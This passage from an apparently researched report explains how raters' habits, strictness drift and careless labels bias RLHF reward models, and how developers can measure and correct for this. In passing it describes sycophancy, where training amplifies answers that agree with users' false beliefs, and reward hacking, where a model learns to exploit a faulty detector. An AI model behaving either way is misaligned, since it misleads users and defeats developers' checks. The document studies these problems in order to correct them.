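| Pair T | 18% | 24% | +6 |

The month effect is the average change in the anchors, (4 + 5 + 6)/3, or 5 points. The rejection rate for pair T rose by 6 points, so subtracting the month effect leaves 1 point. The margin of error on that point is about 6.5 points either way, so there's no sign that the developer's model became worse. Most of the uncertainty comes from pair T, so adding more anchors would reduce it only a little.

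The calculation has to compare each anchor with its own earlier results. Suppose the developer stopped using anchor R after the first month and averaged the anchors in use each month. The average would fall from 20 per cent in month 1 to 19.5 per cent in month 3, and the raters would seem slightly more lenient even though they had become stricter on both remaining pairs. Chatbot Arena's site-wide figures were similarly misleading because weaker models disappeared from the comparisons.

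Chen and colleagues tested the method on 18 models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the month effects using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted them from the votes on its own pairs. Before the subtraction, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was clear for 17 of the 18 models. Afterwards, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a clear rise and one had a clear fall, so a shared correction works well on average but can be wrong for a particular model.

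An anchor answer from an old model may also come to look dated, and raters may mark it down for a style that current models no longer use. The month effect estimated from the anchors would then be too large for newer answers. To check for this, the developer can add fresh anchors every few months, keep the old ones long enough for the two sets to overlap, and see whether both give the same estimate.

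Subtracting a single month effect is useful for scores and verdicts on acceptability. It doesn't help with choices between two answers, because greater strictness lowers the ratings of both. For choices, the developer has to track which answer raters prefer in anchor pairs that differ in only one cue, such as the same content written as a list and as paragraphs.

Developers should subtract the change in raters' standards if they want to know whether a model has become worse. They should leave it in if they want to know whether people are satisfied today, because an answer that was good enough two years ago may no longer be. Chen and colleagues advise publishing the figures with and without this adjustment.

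## How rater habits enter the trained model, and how to correct for them

Anchor items can show a developer that raters have come to prefer longer answers. The effect on users depends on how training handles that preference. Careless choices and habitual ones affect the trained model very differently, even when a dataset contains as many of one as the other.

### Coin flips and a shared habit

Suppose careful raters would choose answer A over answer B 80 per cent of the time, but 40 per cent of the labels are coin flips. A then wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68 per cent of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins, so it falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A still scores higher, because coin flips pull every preference towards an even split without reversing it. A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 30 points to 18, so the developer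 can recover the lost precision by buying roughly (30/18)², or 2.8, times as many labels.

Suppose two answers are equally good, so careful raters split evenly between them, but 40 per cent of the labels come from raters who pick the longer answer 90 per cent of the time. The longer answer wins 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 66 per cent, of the comparisons, which gives it an undeserved reward advantage of 0.66. Collecting more labels from the same pool reduces the margin of error, from about 9 points with 100 labels to about 1 point with 10,000, but the estimate still settles on 66 per cent instead of 50.

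The habit of favouring longer answers can also put answers in the wrong order. Suppose the shorter answer is better, and the 60 per cent of raters who are careful choose it 75 per cent of the time, while the other 40 per cent choose it 10 per cent of the time. It then wins only 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 49 per cent, of the votes. To reach half, it would need about 77 per cent of the careful raters' votes.

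Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. Swapping 20 per cent of pairs does the same damage as choosing at random in 40 per cent, because half of random choices are right anyway. With 10 per cent swapped, the models' accuracy at predicting choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and one model stayed above 61 per cent with 30 per cent swapped. The gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected answers shrank steadily as more pairs were swapped, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a good deal of careless rating.

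Swapping half the pairs removed all information from the labels, but the scores still tracked answer length. A developer who finds that a reward model gives long answers higher scores therefore can't assume that it learned this from the raters. Training a second model on shuffled labels would show how much of the effect appears without the raters' judgments.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports less harm from systematic errors than from random ones. Accuracy on a standard test was 84 per cent with the original data, between 81 and 85 per cent when the researchers shifted ratings systematically, and 76 per cent when they randomised half the labels. The systematic errors they tested were mistakes in the use of the rating scale, which are closer to strictness than to taste. A preference for length is more dangerous than these mistakes because it always favours the same kind of answer.

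### What training does with a false reward gap

In the last step of RLHF, the algorithm also applies a penalty of strength b for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/b). A reward gap of 0.66 therefore multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.66/b), which is about 4 when b is 0.5 and over 700 when b is 0.1.

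In the data, the longer answer won only 66 per cent of the time. If the starting model wrote the longer answer half the time, the trained model would write it 79 per cent of the time at the higher penalty and more than 99 per cent at the lower one. Even if the starting model wrote it only once in 100 attempts, the trained model would write it 88 per cent of the time at the lower penalty.

A weak penalty also amplifies real differences in quality, but the habit makes those differences look smaller in the preference data. For example, careful raters might prefer a shorter answer 80 per cent of the time. Without the habit, training with b at 0.1 would multiply that answer's odds by about a million. With the habit, the answer wins 52 per cent of comparisons, and training multiplies its odds by 2.2. These figures assume that training reaches a perfect optimum and that only two answers are possible.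 In practice, developers stop training earlier, and answers differ in many ways at once.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the general rule. If raters make a share f of their judgements in an altered state, and that state moves the probability of a choice by δ, the overall probability moves by f × δ. In the example above, f and δ are both 0.4, so the shift is 16 percentage points. Their own, milder example sets f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, which turns an even split into 53:47 and produces a reward gap of 0.12. Training would then multiply the odds by about 1.3 when b is 0.5 and by 3.3 when b is 0.1. Correlation between raters makes such a shift harder to measure precisely but does not change its expected size.

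Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters who work for a long time under distressing conditions become psychologically strained and start to prefer replies that immediately acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. They have no data on raters, and the hypothesis rests mainly on reports about content moderators. They chose the numbers in their calculation only to illustrate it. They predict that the preference grows with exposure, but only a company with records of each rater's work could check. The calculation doesn't depend on what causes the shift, so it applies equally to one that comes from practice.

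Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a better-documented bias, raters' preference for answers that agree with the user. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common when answers that show it have a higher average value of exp(reward/b) than the rest, where b is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. When the penalty is strong, the condition reduces to a higher average reward. When it is weak, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can decide the result.

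Their analysis also shows why counting wins can mislead an auditor. For example, raters might compare one answer that agrees with a user's mistake against ten that correct it. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60 per cent of the time, but to the tenth, which is superb, only 2 per cent of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall. But rewards follow the average log-odds, which is slightly negative, so the reward model would slightly disfavour agreement.

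Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a false belief to factual questions, with wording like "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and generated 64 answers per prompt that went along with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Answers that agreed had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common as the number of candidates grew, while on the others it made agreement rarer. The study did not look at the raters behind the reward models, so it does not show whether their experience contributed.

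### Changing whose labels count

A cap on the number of labels per rater works if the habit is concentrated among the busiest people. Suppose the habitual labels all come from the 57 most active of 1,000 raters, who supply about 40 per cent of the data, much as the busiest workers did on Mechanical Turk. A cap that made every rater contribute equally would reduce their share to 5.7 per cent. The longer answer would then win 52 per cent of the time instead of 66 per cent, and the false reward gap would fall from 0.66 to 0.09. If occasional raters have the habit just as often, the longer answer would still win 66 per cent of the time under the cap.

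*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) provides a theoretical argument for caps. It derives a limit on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error across all users. Collecting more labels from the same raters lowers this limit only so far, for the same reason that the effective number of raters matters. For a fixed budget, the limit is lowest when every label comes from a new rater, but this is rarely practical because a developer would have to brief each rater for a single comparison. The result also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the users, and veterans are not a random sample.

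A developer can also change the mix of new and experienced raters. Cutting the share of habitual labels from 40 to 10 per cent would lower the longer answer's win rate to 54 per cent and the false gap to 0.16. Changing the mix helps only if the records of experience are roughly right and newcomers judge more like the intended users.

If the data already exist, the developer can give newcomers' labels more weight instead of buying new ones, but this reduces precision. If newcomers supplied 10 per cent of 100,000 labels and the developer gives their labels half the total weight, the full set becomes about as informative as 36,000 equally weighted labels.

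### Why agreement between raters misses a shared habit

Many statistical corrections don't need records of raters' experience because they infer each rater's reliability from the labels. The standard approach goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. It starts with a guess at the right answers, gives more weight to raters who tend to match them, revises the answers using those weights, and repeats until the results stop changing much.

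This can work well for coin flips. In the first example, a label is right 80 per cent of the time, because the careful labels count as right and so do half of the coin flips. If p is the true preference for A, the program solves 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.68 and gets 0.8, the correct value.

The same correction worsens the error caused by the shared habit. It treats the raters' choices as a stronger preference obscured by carelessness, so it raises the longer answer's share from 66 to 77 per cent and widens the false gap from 0.66 to 1.19.

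Estimating each rater's reliability separately does not solve the problem. When two answers are equally good, two raters with the habit choose the same one 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while any pair that includes a careful rater agrees only half the time. If 40 per cent of the pool has the habit, a habitual rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 63 per cent of the time and a careful rater 50 per cent. The program would therefore rate the habitual raters as more reliable. Careful raters also agree with each other when one answer is clearly better, so the danger is greatest when the answers are close in quality.

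Repeating pairs also fails to reveal a preference for length, since a rater who always prefers longer answers will make most of the same choices again. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar rater, who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and passes every test of consistency. They suggest comparing how different groups respond to the same items and asking raters how they understand the criteria. To detect a preference for length, the developer needs some standard from outside the pool of raters, such as the choices of ordinary users or pairs in which the longer answer contains a known error.

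Another risk is treating a minority's taste as unreliability. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. If newcomers are a small part of a pool and prefer shorter answers, weighting raters by their agreement with others could reduce the newcomers' influence further.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the model being trained to find suspect labels. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Labels that match the model's ranking keep their full weight, and the method adjusts only those that conflict with it. With 10 to 30 per cent of labels flipped, the resulting model outperformed one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. However, if raters' shared habits have already biased the model towards longer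 answers, the conflicting labels will include many genuine choices of the shorter answer. According to the paper, no method can reliably find randomly flipped labels among closely matched answers when each comparison has only one judgement.

### Adding the rater and the length to the formula

The Bradley–Terry model can include a term for the rater. In a version that *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes, each rater has a number t that multiplies the reward gap. A rater with t at 1 follows the usual formula, while one with t at 0 chooses at random. This number captures carelessness but not a taste for length, which needs its own term:

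P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t × (rA − rB) + h × d)))

Here d is how much longer A is than B, in standard deviations, and h is how strongly this rater favors length for its own sake. After fitting the formula, the developer would train the language model on the rewards alone, without h × d.

The raters' choices alone can't determine the average h. If t is 1 for everyone, raising every rater's h by 0.2 and lowering the reward by 0.2 for each standard deviation of length leaves every predicted probability the same. The developer can therefore learn from the choices that one rater favors length more than another, but not whether the pool as a whole values length too much. That requires something beyond the choices, such as an assumption that h averages zero among newcomers. Pairs with the same content at two lengths also help, because the extra words add nothing.

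A more direct control is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar penalty for agreement, which lowers the reward of answers that endorse a false belief just enough that training does not make them more common than they were in the starting model. They prove that, of all the ways to achieve this, the penalty keeps the trained model closest to the one ordinary training would produce. In the example with two equally good answers, the equivalent length penalty subtracts 0.66 from the longer answer's reward, which restores the starting model's odds.

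Length is easy to count, but agreement with a false belief can be implicit, which makes it harder to detect. A language model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper does not test the penalty in training. A length penalty also treats extra words as worthless. If the longer answer about sleep warns against mixing sleeping pills with alcohol, the penalty removes a justified advantage. If the starting model was already too wordy, holding its answers to their old length leaves them too wordy.

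Developers can also control for length when they evaluate a model. AlpacaEval 2, a common test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, reports a win rate adjusted for differences in length. This adjustment helps stop a wordy model from looking better than it is, but it does not make the model less wordy.

### Tests of methods that take account of the rater

Two studies tested reliability weights on MultiPref, a preference dataset that identifies its 227 raters. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimated during language model training how often each rater's choices were correct, and used the estimates to weight the labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimated the reliabilities before training and also gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. The table shows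 the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Study | Starting model | Ordinary DPO | With reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |

Every figure rose, though chance could explain the smallest gain. On a harder test, Huang and colleagues' method raised the Llama model's win rate from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent but lowered the Qwen model's from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent. The method classed 29 per cent of the MultiPref pairs as ties and dropped them from training, whereas simple averaging classed 12 per cent as ties. Dropping doubtful pairs does not fully explain the gains, because removing the pairs that raters had marked as low-confidence raised the Llama model's score by only half a point.

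These results suggest that weighting helps with unreliable labels, at least for small models. They don't show that it removes habits raters share, since an AI judge decided which answers were better. Cao and colleagues also checked their reliability estimates by adding errors to copies of a dataset, and the estimates followed the true values closely. But those errors were random, which is the kind such methods handle best. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as reliable.

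The lowest reliability scores that Huang and colleagues found on MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. If newcomers have few labels, the method could reduce their weight because they are new. A developer could prevent this by starting each rater's score at the average and moving it only as evidence accumulates.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) does this for scores. The method estimates how generous each rater is and how widely their scores spread, keeping the estimates closer to the average for raters who have given few scores. On PRISM, it reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. It needed about five ratings per person to beat a single formula for everyone, and it made predictions worse for 28 per cent of people. Most of the improvement remained when Raj fitted the method to earlier scores and tested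 it on later ones, so people's use of the scale was fairly stable. But nobody in the analysis had scored more than 144 answers, far fewer than a rater judges on a six-week contract.

The correction left accuracy on pairwise choices at 68.3 per cent, since rescaling one person's scores doesn't change their order. But using the corrected rewards to relabel the pairs and train a new model raised accuracy on people outside the training data by 8.8 percentage points in a single run with one model and by an average of 12.9 points in seven runs with another.

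Barreto and colleagues built a reward model that can score the same answer differently for different people. It learns features from everyone's choices and separate weights for each person. It estimates a new user's weights from a few comparisons that user makes. The model's advantage over an ordinary reward model grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed. When everyone has the same preferences, their theory predicts no benefit, and the more flexible model may need more data.

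If experienced and new raters in a pool have different preferences, a model of this kind could learn both sets and let the developer choose between them. But it could not recover the new raters' preferences from a pool in which everyone has the experienced raters' habit. None of these four studies compared experienced raters with new ones.

### Testing on raters left out of training

A developer can check whether a model has learned the habits of particular people by testing it on examples from other people. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) did this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* with three datasets of language puzzles written by crowdworkers. They trained a model on most of the workers' examples and tested it on examples from workers it had not seen. On one dataset, whose 84 workers had written 5,457 science questions, accuracy on the unseen workers' questions was up to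 23 percentage points lower than on a random sample of the same size.

To test whether the unseen workers had simply written harder questions, the researchers took the most prolific workers one at a time and moved 10 to 30 per cent of each worker's examples into the training data, keeping the total the same. On two of the datasets, accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had been unfamiliar with the writer. On the third, which had about 400,000 examples from 380 workers and was less dominated by a few of them, accuracy hardly changed.

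These workers wrote whole sentences, which reveal far more of a person's style than a click on A or B, so the drop for raters is probably smaller. The InstructGPT team tested on contractors left out of training and found a drop of less than three points, but the test could not detect a habit that all the contractors shared.

In the example with the shared habit, a model that always prefers the longer of two equally good answers would correctly predict 90 per cent of the choices made by any rater with the habit, including raters whose choices were not in its training data. It would correctly predict half the choices of newcomers without the habit. The useful test is therefore to train the model on experienced raters' choices and check how well it predicts new raters' choices on the same pairs.

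If accuracy falls, the developer can follow the second step from Geva and colleagues by moving some of the newcomers' choices into the training data. If accuracy on their remaining choices then rises, that would mean the newcomers have a consistent taste of their own. If it stays low, they may be less consistent.

### The argument that the problem is small

A large dataset may average out careless errors, but it averages out habits only if they point in different directions. In an experiment for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), about a third of 300,000 labels differed from the correct ones, and performance still followed nearly the same trend as with clean labels. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. A formula had generated these errors at random, so they resembled carelessness more than habit. If another 40 per cent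 of the labels came from raters who picked the shorter answer 90 per cent of the time, the two habits would cancel out. That balance is plausible in a varied pool, but less so among people who have spent six weeks with the same guidelines and the same models.

AI feedback removes the tired or bored rater. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or from other models, which could avoid inheriting raters' biases. An AI judge also applies the same standard until someone changes its instructions or replaces it. But using one AI judge for every label reduces the effective number of raters to one. AI judges also showed a stronger preference for length than people did in *MTalk-Bench*, and many of them were trained on human preferences.

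The strongest case is for rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. Raters' tastes don't affect these rewards, so if one favours wrong answers, the test is at fault. The more of a model's training uses these rewards, the less raters' habits can affect its mathematics and programming. These tests can't measure whether advice about sleep should be one sentence or a page of bullet points, so human or AI judges still have to provide that part of the reward.

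The habit may also be much weaker than in the example. In the WebGPT comparisons, people chose the longer answer 55.7 per cent of the time. Even if none of that preference were justified, the false reward gap would be 0.23, and training would multiply the odds of the longer answer by 1.6 when b is 0.5 and by about 10 when b is 0.1. If newcomers also lean towards longer answers, practice would account for only part of the gap.
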